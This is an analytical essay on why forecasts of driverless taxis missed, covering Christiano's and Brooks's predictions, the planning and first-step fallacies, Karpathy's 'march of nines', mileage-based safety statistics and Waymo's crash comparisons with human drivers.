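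### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked which jobs computers would take over, and argued that a computer needs either explicit rules or a pattern to match. They gave the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic, and said it was hard to imagine anyone finding the rules for it. The driver has to judge the speed of approaching cars, watch for pedestrians and guess what other drivers intend.

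Six years later Google revealed that its cars were already driving themselves on public roads. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down all the rules, but they did not expect engineers to get round this by combining laser measurements, detailed maps and models learned from data.

How wrong the prediction was depends on the standard. As a claim about what computers could ever do, it failed within six years. But Google's cars still had a trained driver aboard in 2010, and as late as 2018 reporters in the Phoenix suburbs found Waymo's vans hesitating at this kind of turn. A business that had read the prediction as advice not to expect driverless taxis for fifteen years would have done very well.

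Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* that it was not obvious that AI drivers would match people on cost and quality even by 2043. As evidence, they cited Waymo's valuation of only $30 billion, but by February 2026 investors valued the company at $126 billion. The valuation was poor evidence for the forecast, which could still turn out right because nobody has shown that the cost will come down to a human driver's level.

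### Christiano's bets

In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet money at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed that he made about a dozen such bets. He put the chance at 60% in April 2016, 50–60% by mid-2017, and under half by 2018.

He lost them all. In July 2023 he thought that only Phoenix clearly met the bar, and had done so since 2022. He thought he should have said 30–40%, given that he had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject. But he thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the exact date depended on chance events such as the pandemic.

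Events in the months after he lost gave his view some support. In July 2023 Cruise was operating in, or preparing for, at least seven cities. If an accident that October had not ended Cruise's driverless service, the tenth city might well have come a year or more sooner.

When he conceded, Christiano gave new estimates. His median was 2.5 years, or about January 2026, until a member of the public could hail a driverless car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities. Some of his old bets had also required the service to cover more than half the commutes in each city, including those in bad weather and those that end outside the service area. His estimate for meeting that requirement was 3.5 years, or early 2027. He had changed both numbers within a minute of posting them, and told readers to take this as a sign of how tentative they were.

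Waymo met the condition of the 2016 bets in late February 2026, when it reached its tenth metropolitan area, about two years and seven months late. It took almost ten years, while Christiano had allowed a little over seven.

The condition he set in 2023 is harder to judge. Orlando, one of the ten areas, is not among the 50 largest cities. San Jose is, and by November 2025 Waymo was driving from there to San Francisco with no one at the wheel. If San Jose and San Francisco count separately, the total was exactly ten in late February, a month after his median. If they count as one area, Nashville brought the total to ten some time before September.

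On a stricter reading, an invitation from a waiting list does not count as being able to hail a car, and the condition came true in August 2026 at the earliest, when the waiting lists in Dallas and Houston ended. Holt (2026), in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*, counted 14 cities on 1 September, 13 of them among the 50 largest. However, Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, notes that Waymo was opening the newest three gradually.

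So he was between one month and perhaps a year late, which is very good for a number he revised within a minute. One accurate forecast doesn't show much skill, since a median can be close by luck. The commuting condition still looks doubtful for early 2027. Nobody publishes the share of commutes that Waymo could serve, but the company's suspension of freeway rides in November 2026 must have reduced that share.

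### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks made his forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every January since. Most take the form "no earlier than", so only an early arrival can prove them wrong.

| Prediction of January 2018 | No earlier than | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Arguably beaten by three months; Brooks disagrees |
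| Such taxis in 10 major cities, in cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Ten cities in February 2026, but not in dual-use cars |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 largest cities | 2028 | Waymo serves 15 |
| Driverless taxis that go from any address to any other, in one major city | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by January 2025, which Brooks counts only in part |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Not yet |

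In his eighth scorecard, from January 2026, Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well but had been slightly too optimistic overall. This is fair for the whole list, which also covers robots and space flight. His clearest mistake on cars was indeed optimism. He had predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, and they are far below that.

His predictions about driverless taxis were less accurate than he admits. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, three months before the first date he gave. He can answer that the service ran in suburbs and that staff helped the cars remotely, an objection he also makes about San Francisco. Both answers may be sound, but he is judging his own predictions, and he decided the close results in his own favor.

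His prediction about 50 cities looks safe. In January he pointed out that even if Waymo doubled to ten cities in 2026, it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. Waymo has since more than doubled its cities, and would now need to grow a little more than threefold.

His newer remarks on Tesla were less accurate. In the same scorecard he wrote that a Tesla taxi without a steering wheel was years away from any realistic deployment. Eight months later, Tesla began offering public rides in one, though so few that he could still argue the deployment wasn't realistic.

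### Whether the experts were overoptimistic

After losing his bets, Christiano drew the unpopular conclusion that the impression of wild optimism about self-driving cars comes from headlines, company valuations and Musk. He said that most of the people he had asked in 2016, in technology and in universities, thought his 50% estimate was too high, and that the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy.

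His own sample can't settle this, because people who agreed with him had no reason to bet. Surveys from the time are better evidence, and they mostly support him. At a symposium on automated vehicles in July 2014, the organisers asked about 500 specialists when they would trust a fully robotic car to take their children to school. More than half said 2030 at the earliest, and about one in ten said never. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would outperform people at driving a truck was 2027. That summer BMW and Ford were promising driverless cars for 2021.

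Neither survey included a question about driverless taxis in ten cities, and trusting a car with your child is a demanding standard. Still, the specialists' dates are six to nine years later than the carmakers' and do not seem unreasonable now.

The main evidence on the other side is a table of 31 forecasts from 1940 to 2023, compiled by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who grade 27 as overoptimistic and 4 as not yet known. Not everyone outside the companies was cautious. The 27 include a 2016 report by a Stanford panel of mostly academic researchers, which the table records as expecting self-driving cars by 2020.

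The table by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders has weaknesses. Two entries, from Herbert Simon in 1965 and a 1973 survey, are about machines doing human work in general, and eight of the others are Musk's. They also graded the forecasts on the assumption that the forecasters meant cars in widespread use or on sale, and they admit that some of the forecasts would pass if pilot taxi services counted.

Allyn-Feuer's own record has a similar problem. He says he predicted in print in 2016 that Level 4 cars would be neither commercial nor close to it by 2021, and he counts this as correct. But Waymo was running a paid Level 4 service in the Phoenix suburbs before 2021, so the prediction was wrong as worded, although he was right about the carmakers he was responding to.

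Investments are harder to interpret as predictions than statements are. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that companies and investors spent about $100 billion on self-driving over a decade, in pursuit of a market worth a trillion dollars or more. An investor who expected the winners to be worth a trillion would break even with a one-in-ten chance of success. High valuations are therefore compatible, as Christiano says, with thinking that the cars would probably be late, so they don't show what investors believed.

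The executives, some of whom, like Urmson, were among the best engineers in the field, were wildly overoptimistic, but specialists as a group were not, at least in the surveys.

### Why the public dates were early

The planning fallacy, which psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979, is a well-tested explanation for part of this. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. They add up the time for each step they can imagine, which leaves out the steps nobody has thought of yet.

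Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested the idea in 1994 on 37 students who were finishing a thesis. On average, the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took 55. The optimism disappeared when people in the same research predicted how long somebody else would take.

The planning fallacy is consistent with Urmson's team giving earlier dates than the specialists in the surveys. It also implies that companies would be too optimistic even in private, where they had nobody to impress, and there is some evidence that they were. An internal Uber plan from 2016, disclosed in a court case, assumed 75,000 self-driving cars by 2019. But the planning fallacy is a poor explanation for Musk giving much the same answer every year for a decade, because he had eleven years of feedback, while the students were each writing a single thesis.

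Incentives better explain why the predictions were repeated. Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* describes the April 2019 event at which Musk predicted robotaxis for the following year to investors he had invited to see Tesla's work on self-driving. Within two weeks Tesla raised more than $2 billion. Customers also paid for the software in advance, and Brooks thinks many were persuaded by the prospect of a car that would soon earn money as a taxi.

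The wrong predictions had few consequences. When investors sued Tesla over the missed dates, a federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, accepting the company's argument that such statements were vague corporate optimism.

Musk may nevertheless have believed what he said. In 2023 he admitted that he had been wrong before and might be again. Urmson's case is also evidence against a purely financial explanation of the predictions, since he spoke of a timeline of decades while running a company that needed investors.

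The remaining explanation is that people mostly remember the forecasts that were widely publicized. Hudson Labs (2026) lists 151 public predictions that Musk made about Tesla between February 2019 and May 2026, about 21 a year, while a researcher whose median estimate is 2027 gives it once, in a survey. Reporters also leave out forecasters' caveats, as they did with Urmson's remark about his son.

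Even without Musk's eight entries and the two that are not about driving, 18 of the remaining 21 forecasts in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table were overoptimistic. But they collected the forecasts after most of the deadlines had passed, for an essay arguing that AI takes longer than people expect, so the failure rate would be high even if the typical forecast had been sensible. The 2016 survey of researchers doesn't have this problem, because Grace and her colleagues recorded the answers before anyone knew how they would turn out. The date it gave for trucks is next year.

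## Why a good demonstration misleads

Many of the people who gave the early dates had seen a car drive itself well. When Sergey Brin promised public rides within five years, Google's cars had already completed the ten difficult routes the company had set for them. People who see a drive like that naturally conclude that the work is nearly finished, which assumes that the remaining work is of the same kind and will go about as fast.

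### The first-step fallacy

In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) recalled that early progress had convinced many of his colleagues in machine translation that they would soon have a working system. They had solved many problems quickly, and an expert reader could often make sense of the output. But the problems they had solved were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

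Sensible researchers tend to do the easy parts first, so their early speed is a poor guide to how long the rest will take. In 1995, roughly ten years after Dickmanns began, VaMP drove about 95% of the way from Munich to Odense. At that pace, the last 5% would have taken about six months, but Steve Mahan's ride in Austin came twenty years after VaMP's trip. The 95% was a share of motorway kilometres, and most of the remaining work was in places VaMP never went, such as city streets full of pedestrians.

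The remaining work may also need a different method. According to Macklovitch (1995), Bar-Hillel thought a good translator needs instant access to an unlimited number of facts about the world, which people can infer without having memorised them. Better dictionaries and grammar rules would not provide those facts.

According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), Bar-Hillel described "the fallacy of the first step" at a conference in 1967. He argued that the distance from not doing something to doing it badly is usually much shorter than from doing it badly to doing it correctly. If a computer plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well, he said, you can't deduce that it will play the rest well.

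The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI research, took up the phrase in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), objecting that first-step thinking assumes that the last step will succeed. Someone who climbs a hill, he wrote, has no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes his fuller definition in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), in which researchers picture a continuous path to AI and count every improvement, however trivial, as progress along it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

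The history of self-driving cars supports Bar-Hillel's warning about distance much better than Dreyfus's warning about direction. Google's 2010 test cars led to a driverless taxi service, run by the same project, ten years later. The motorway cars of the 1990s are a better example of Dreyfus's warning, since engineers reached driverless operation with laser sensors and detailed maps that those cars did not have. Even they don't fit it completely, because ALVINN steered with a small neural network in 1989 and today's cars depend on much larger ones.

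Dreyfus went further and concluded that there was no reason to think AI researchers were making any progress towards AI. Pointing out the fallacy doesn't establish this. An early success doesn't guarantee the last step, but that doesn't mean the last step is impossible.

### Moravec's paradox

People tend to judge how hard a task is by how much effort it takes them. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that this is a bad guide to what is hard for computers, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

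Moravec's explanation, which Mitchell quotes, is that evolution has had about a billion years to refine how animals sense the world and move through it, and that deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. The old abilities work so well that we don't notice using them, so we leave them out when we describe a task.

An experienced driver describing what driving involves will probably mention steering, braking, mirrors and traffic lights. She is unlikely to mention recognising a child half hidden by a parked van, or telling from a man's stance that he is about to step into the road. An engineer who planned the work from her description would leave out much of the hardest part. Moravec's paradox therefore helps to explain which steps planners overlook in the planning fallacy.

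The paradox is a rule of thumb, and its usual examples are striking partly because people picked them for that reason. Plenty of tasks are hard for both people and machines, or easy for both. Not everyone was misled, either. Levy and Murnane chose the left turn across traffic as their example in 2004 because they saw how much judgement it takes. It is also hard to believe that Chris Urmson, whose team worked on perception every day, thought it was easy.

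### Mitchell's four fallacies on the road

Mitchell opens her paper with failed predictions about driverless cars for 2020, including *Business Insider*'s forecast of 10 million. She attributes overconfidence about AI in general to four fallacies. Each has a version that applies to driving, though the driving record supports some more than others.

Mitchell first criticizes the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, which is the first-step fallacy again. In driving, people make the same mistake when they treat staying in lane on a motorway as an early part of driving anywhere. What happened after 1995 supports her on this. But Mitchell also says that the unexpected obstacle on the supposed continuum has always been common sense, meaning the basic grasp of objects, causes and other people that infants have. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million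 miles without a person at the wheel, and nobody claims that they have common sense. A narrow system got much further than her argument would have led a reader to expect, although remote staff still help the cars when they are stuck.

Her next fallacy, for which she draws on Moravec, is the assumption that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines. She quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 rule that AI can probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes an ordinary person less than a second. Much of driving consists of such judgements, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public four years later, so Ng's rule was not absurd. But it leaves out reliability. A driver makes many of these judgements on every trip, so a machine that gets each one right 99% of the time would be too unreliable to use.

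The driving record is the best evidence that this reasoning is a fallacy. In 2023, a Cruise taxi misclassified a collision with a woman and dragged her. A human driver would very likely have known at once that someone might be under the car.

Mitchell takes the name of the third fallacy, "wishful mnemonics", from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers would label part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" instead, to see whether they could still convince anyone that it did. The obvious example in driving is Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which needed a person to watch it. Mitchell cites a 2021 *Car and Driver* article reporting that Tesla told California's regulators the software was not capable of autonomous driving. Ordinary verbs can mislead in the same way. When an engineer says that a car "sees"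 a cyclist, she means that software has attached a label and a predicted path to a cluster of sensor readings. Such language may well have confused customers and reporters, but it's less clear that it fooled the engineers, who had records of every failure.

The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell argues that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a social life, so faster computers running better software may not be enough to match it. The driving record gives this little support, since a Waymo car can drive without fearing a crash. Brooks's encounter with the Waymo that kept trying to squeeze past a half-unloaded truck is consistent with the idea that people predict pedestrians well because they have been pedestrians, but it is equally consistent with a shortage of training examples. The taxis don't refute Mitchell's claim, because it is about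 human-level intelligence.

### Karpathy's ride

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview published by Patel, he describes a ride around Palo Alto that a friend at Waymo, then still part of Google, gave him in "2014 or something like that". The drive was perfect, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close, but it took many more years.

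To see how little the ride proved, suppose that a car makes a mistake that needs a human to take over once every m miles on average, and that the mistakes strike at random. The chance that it completes a ride of d miles without one is

$$P = e^{-d/m}$$

A car that fails once in 100 miles has about a 90% chance of completing a ten-mile ride without a failure. The table compares five cars with different failure rates. The last column is for a hypothetical service that gives 10,000 ten-mile rides a week. Waymo gave that many rides a week in May 2023, but the ten-mile length is invented.

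| Average miles between failures | Chance of a faultless ten-mile ride | Failures a week in 10,000 rides |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | 1 |

A passenger would almost certainly have the same experience in any of the bottom three cars, and probably in the second as well. Yet the second car would strand or endanger a thousand riders a week, and the last only one. After ten miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the car averages more than 3.3 miles between failures. Showing an average of more than 100 miles with the same confidence would take about 300 miles without a failure.

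On a motorway trip in 1995, the safety driver of the self-driving car VaMP stepped in about every 9 kilometres. At that rate, the car had roughly a one-in-six chance of driving ten miles without help. Yet its longest run without help was 158 kilometres, or 98 miles. If the failures had occurred at random, the chance of a run that long anywhere on the trip would have been less than one in 100,000. They must have clustered on difficult stretches and left others almost free of trouble, so anyone who had ridden only those 98 miles would have thought the problem was solved.

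Showing only the best of several attempts has a similar effect. A car that fails once every ten miles on average has a 37% chance of a faultless ten-mile ride, but if its makers try five times, they have a 90% chance of filming at least one, the same chance that a car ten times as reliable has on a single attempt. Karpathy doesn't suggest that anyone did this to him, and a live ride is harder to edit than a film.

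Karpathy uses the term "demo-to-product gap" for the distance between the ride and a service people can rely on. He thinks the gap is widest where failure has serious consequences, as in driving, because each further nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. Patel raised with him the common view that much of the delay came from the difficulty of making perception robust, which would fit Moravec's paradox.

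Some of the remaining problems had not yet arisen at the time of the ride. In 2023, people in San Francisco began immobilising driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. No test drive in 2014 could have revealed this problem, because there were no driverless taxis on the streets then.

### What a demonstration can establish

A short demonstration can rule out a very bad car. A car that fails once a mile on average has about one chance in 22,000 of completing ten miles faultlessly, so Karpathy could safely conclude that the car was better than that, at least on those streets. But ten miles are too few to show whether a decent car is reliable enough to be a product.

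Demonstrations are also the best answer to a claim that something can't be done. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robot arms have since played it. Google's drives similarly countered Levy and Murnane's doubts about computers driving in traffic. A series of demonstrations under similar rules can also show how fast people are making progress, as DARPA's two desert races did.

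How much you learn from a demonstration depends heavily on who picks the test. According to Forbes, Bar-Hillel went to MIT after his 1967 talk to play the chess program that Seymour Papert had praised the day before the talk. At first the program answered within a second or so and made every move by the book. On the tenth move, Bar-Hillel deliberately chose one that no expert would recommend and that the programmer had not prepared for. The program ran for about a minute and a half, then blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win, exposing a weakness that the first nine moves had not revealed.

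The number of trials also matters, as does whether the maker published the failures. Karpathy says he is unimpressed by demonstrations in general, especially ones prepared just to show him, though he thinks a little better of ones he can interact with.

The DARPA races did well on these points. The agency chose the course and gave the desert teams only two hours' notice of it, and everyone could see which vehicles broke down. Tesla's video of October 2016, which did badly, showed a car driving itself from a house to the company's offices, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, testified that the team had mapped the route beforehand and that drivers had taken over during practice runs. He also said that a car had hit a fence during an attempt to show it parking itself.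 The table compares both demonstrations with a paid taxi service.

| | DARPA races | Tesla's 2016 video | Waymo's service in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the route | The organiser | The maker | Riders, within the service area |
| Number of trials | One run per vehicle, 11 to 23 vehicles a race | Several runs, one shown | About 500,000 rides a week |
| Failures | Public on the day | Left out; disclosed in testimony six years later | Waymo must report crashes to regulators, but not every mistake |

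Even in a fair race, each vehicle gets only one trial. Stanley drove 132 miles without a failure in 2005, but from that run we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate was below one per 44 miles. Stanley was also the best of 23 starters, so luck probably helped.

Fair rules also cannot make up for what a demonstration leaves out. Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, complained that a staged translation would impress newspaper readers with its speed, when what mattered was the extra time scientists would need to make sense of the result. DARPA's 2007 race had traffic and an independent judge, but no pedestrians or cyclists. Its results, even if accurate, could not show an investor how the cars would behave outside a school.

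## Reliability and rare situations on the road

In his interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy called the work of adding one equally costly nine after another the "march of nines". If f is the failure rate and c is the cost of one nine, the total effort is

$$E = c \times \log_{10}\frac{1}{f}$$

The negative base-10 logarithm of the failure rate is the number of nines in a system's reliability. It equals 1 when one attempt in ten fails and 3 when one in a thousand fails. If a product needs five nines (99.999% reliability), a version that works 90% of the time is a fifth of the way there on this scale.

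Karpathy thinks Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, though he isn't sure of the number. That would be 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine.

| Further nines needed | Years at three nines in five years | Years at two nines in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 12.5 |

In *TeraSim* (2025), an open-source driving program called Autoware Universe crashed about four times per thousand miles over about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic. The paper estimates that the average human driver crashes about twice per million miles. The gap is a little over three nines, or six to eight years at Karpathy's pace. It would probably be larger for a real car, because the simulator gave the program the exact position of everything around it.

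No company publishes its engineering effort alongside its failure rate, so outsiders can't check Karpathy's rule that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. The rule comes from one project that covered two or three nines, which is too few to tell whether the work per nine is constant or slowly rising.

### Proof by mileage

A company also has to show that it has reached the reliability it wants. The simplest way is to drive a long distance and count the failures. As with Karpathy's ride, a car that fails r times per mile at random has a chance of e^(−rn) of driving n miles without a failure. That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n miles with no failures we can be 95% confident that

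$$r < \frac{3}{n}$$

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to road deaths for the research organisation RAND. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need

$$n = \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death to show that it was no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them.

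The 275 million figure depends on what is counted. Driverless Future points out that RAND counted deaths, and one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead, it gets 291 million miles. But a crash can also involve several vehicles, so the fair comparison for a fleet is the number of vehicles in fatal crashes per mile. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in the urban areas where Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, and about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show that a fleet has a lower rate.

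Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, twice that distance. But in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. With one failure the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and with three it rises to about 7.8/n. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, but don't separate the fatal ones. If one was fatal, we can be 95% confident that Waymo's rate is below 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is below the human figure. If all three were, the bound is 2.9, which is above it.

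Waymo says it has driven too few miles to test its cars' effect on deaths. At the rate of human drivers, its cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June, so the difference between one fatal crash and three matters a lot.

It takes much longer to show that a fleet is clearly safer than human drivers. According to *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019), which reproduces RAND's results, a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to show that its fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo would need more than 50 years to drive that far. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes RAND's figure as 5 billion miles and objects that RAND used statistics unsuited to such small counts, but the answer is in the billions either way. The same test for injuries, which are far more common than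 deaths, takes 161 million miles, a total Waymo passed around the end of 2025.

The driving needed to prove reliability therefore grows much faster than the work Karpathy says is needed to build it, because each further nine takes ten times as many miles to prove. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, estimates more roughly than RAND that proving a car is as safe as human drivers takes 30 million miles, and proving it is a thousand times safer takes 30 billion.

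*Certified Control* (2021) also argues that any change to the code invalidates the earlier miles as statistical evidence. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, and replies that researchers routinely do the same when they study other safety technology. Taken strictly, the objection seems too strong, because it would mean that nobody ever learns anything about a product that gets updates. But a good average over several years can hide a bad recent version, and Waymo has said that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each.

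*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reworked RAND's problem with Bayesian statistics, which let engineers combine road miles with what they already believed from design and testing. The required mileage was still prohibitively high. In an example where the fleet had caused 43 deaths, at a rate consistent with the safety claim, the method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives.

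### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

There is now a lot of evidence on outcomes less rare than death, and it is favourable. Waymo's newest comparison uses the crashes through June 2026 that it must report to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo compares these with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

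In a July 2026 preprint, Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, because Waymo has had to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore. They judged 78% of the crashes too minor to report. Of the rest, 64 involved driverless Waymos.

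| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Human figures | Adjusted for location and unreported injuries | Unadjusted, for whole urban areas |
| Crashes worth reporting to police | Not in the main results | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes in which an airbag opened | 82% fewer | Not compared |
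| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | Not compared |

The close agreement on injuries is reassuring but partly a coincidence, because it rests on different estimates of the human crash rate. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh's team estimates 1.27. Waymo multiplies its rate by about 1.5 to correct for unreported injuries. This correction explains the whole gap between the two human estimates in Phoenix, but without it Waymo's San Francisco estimate would still be more than three times as high as the team's. Most of that remaining difference probably comes from Waymo giving more weight to dense central streets.

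Weighting by location is right in principle, since a car that spends its day downtown will meet more hazards than one in the suburbs. But the estimated benefit depends heavily on this weighting. With the lower human rate, which is corrected only for unreported injuries, Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco would shrink to about 64%.

There are other reasons for caution:

- Almost half of the Waymos in the crashes Teoh's team counted were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. This cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo's airbag figures show a similar reduction and its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.
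- About 48% of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, against 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo may have driven more on slow streets, but nobody has published mileage by speed limit.
- The results vary by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had driven very little.
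- Human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Beating their average is a real benefit to the public, but as Teoh and colleagues say, it doesn't make a car safe.

Waymo's cars are newer than most, but insurance data indicate that this explains little of their safety advantage. A study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), it found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in recent models, and 92% fewer than for all human drivers. Waymo took part in that study, but Teoh's team also found a large advantage in its own analysis, using the mileage Waymo publishes.

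Driverless cars also have a different mix of crashes. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 97% fewer with no other vehicle involved, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares types of crash without using mileage, also finds that intersection crashes and crashes with no other vehicle make up a smaller share for driverless cars. In Teoh's sample, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes.

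### Whether the crash rate follows the march of nines

Waymo has published these comparisons at several mileages, so they offer a rough test of Karpathy's rule.

| Driverless miles | Serious injury or death | Airbag opened | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 57 million | 85% fewer | | |
| 170 million, to December 2025 | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 220 million, to March 2026 | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
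| 271 million, to June 2026 | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The first row is from the peer-reviewed study that eWeek described, and the next two are from Waymo's earlier update and its June post (Waymo, 2026). Six months at Karpathy's pace should add between a fifth and a third of a nine, which would cut the injury rate by roughly 40 to 50%. But over the hundred million miles that Waymo added after December, the injury rate relative to human drivers was about the same as before.

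The whole record contains only about three serious crashes, so the true reduction from the human rate could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The apparent steady improvement, from 15% of the human rate to 5%, is therefore uncertain.

Minor collisions in California suggest the opposite. According to Hubbard, Waymo reported 201 in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. This was the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record, down from about 10 the quarter before. This drop is equivalent to a quarter of a nine in three months, which is faster than Karpathy's rule allows.

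So almost any answer is possible, depending on the measure. Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, most of them probably caused by the driver behind, and better software can do only a little to prevent those. Waymo was also adding cities during this time, and some of its effort went into driving in more places at the same reliability. These data neither confirm nor refute the claim that each step in reliability takes equal effort.

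### A model of the long tail

Later nines are hard to reach partly because of the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. A simple model shows how much experience they demand. Rank the situations from the commonest down, and suppose that the i-th has a frequency proportional to

$$p_i \propto i^{-a}$$

with a greater than 1. A large a means that a few situations make up nearly all driving. When a is close to 1, rare situations account for much more of it.

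After n miles, a fleet has probably met every kind of situation that comes up more than once in n miles. These are roughly the first n^(1/a) on the list. Adding up the frequencies of all the rest gives the chance that the next mile brings a kind the fleet has never met:

$$u(n) \propto \left(n^{1/a}\right)^{1-a} = n^{-(1-1/a)}$$

For a = 2, the exponent is 1/2, so cutting this chance tenfold takes 100 times the mileage. For a = 1.25, the exponent is 1/5, and the same cut takes 100,000 times the mileage.

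This looks hopeless for anyone who drives the same number of miles every year. But if the total mileage doubles every d years, log n rises in a straight line with time, and so does the number of nines. The time for each nine is then constant:

$$T = \frac{d}{(1-1/a)\,\log_{10} 2}$$

Waymo's driverless total rose from 127 million miles to 271 million in the nine months to June 2026, doubling about every eight months. The last column of the table assumes this rate of doubling continues.

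| a | Extra mileage for one nine | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 times | 3.4 |
| 2 | 100 times | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 6.8 |
| 1.25 | 100,000 times | 11.4 |

This would explain why an engineer inside a growing project feels that every nine takes about as long as the last, even though at a = 2 each nine requires a hundred times as much driving as the one before. To reach Karpathy's pace, the data would then have to double every three to four and a half months.

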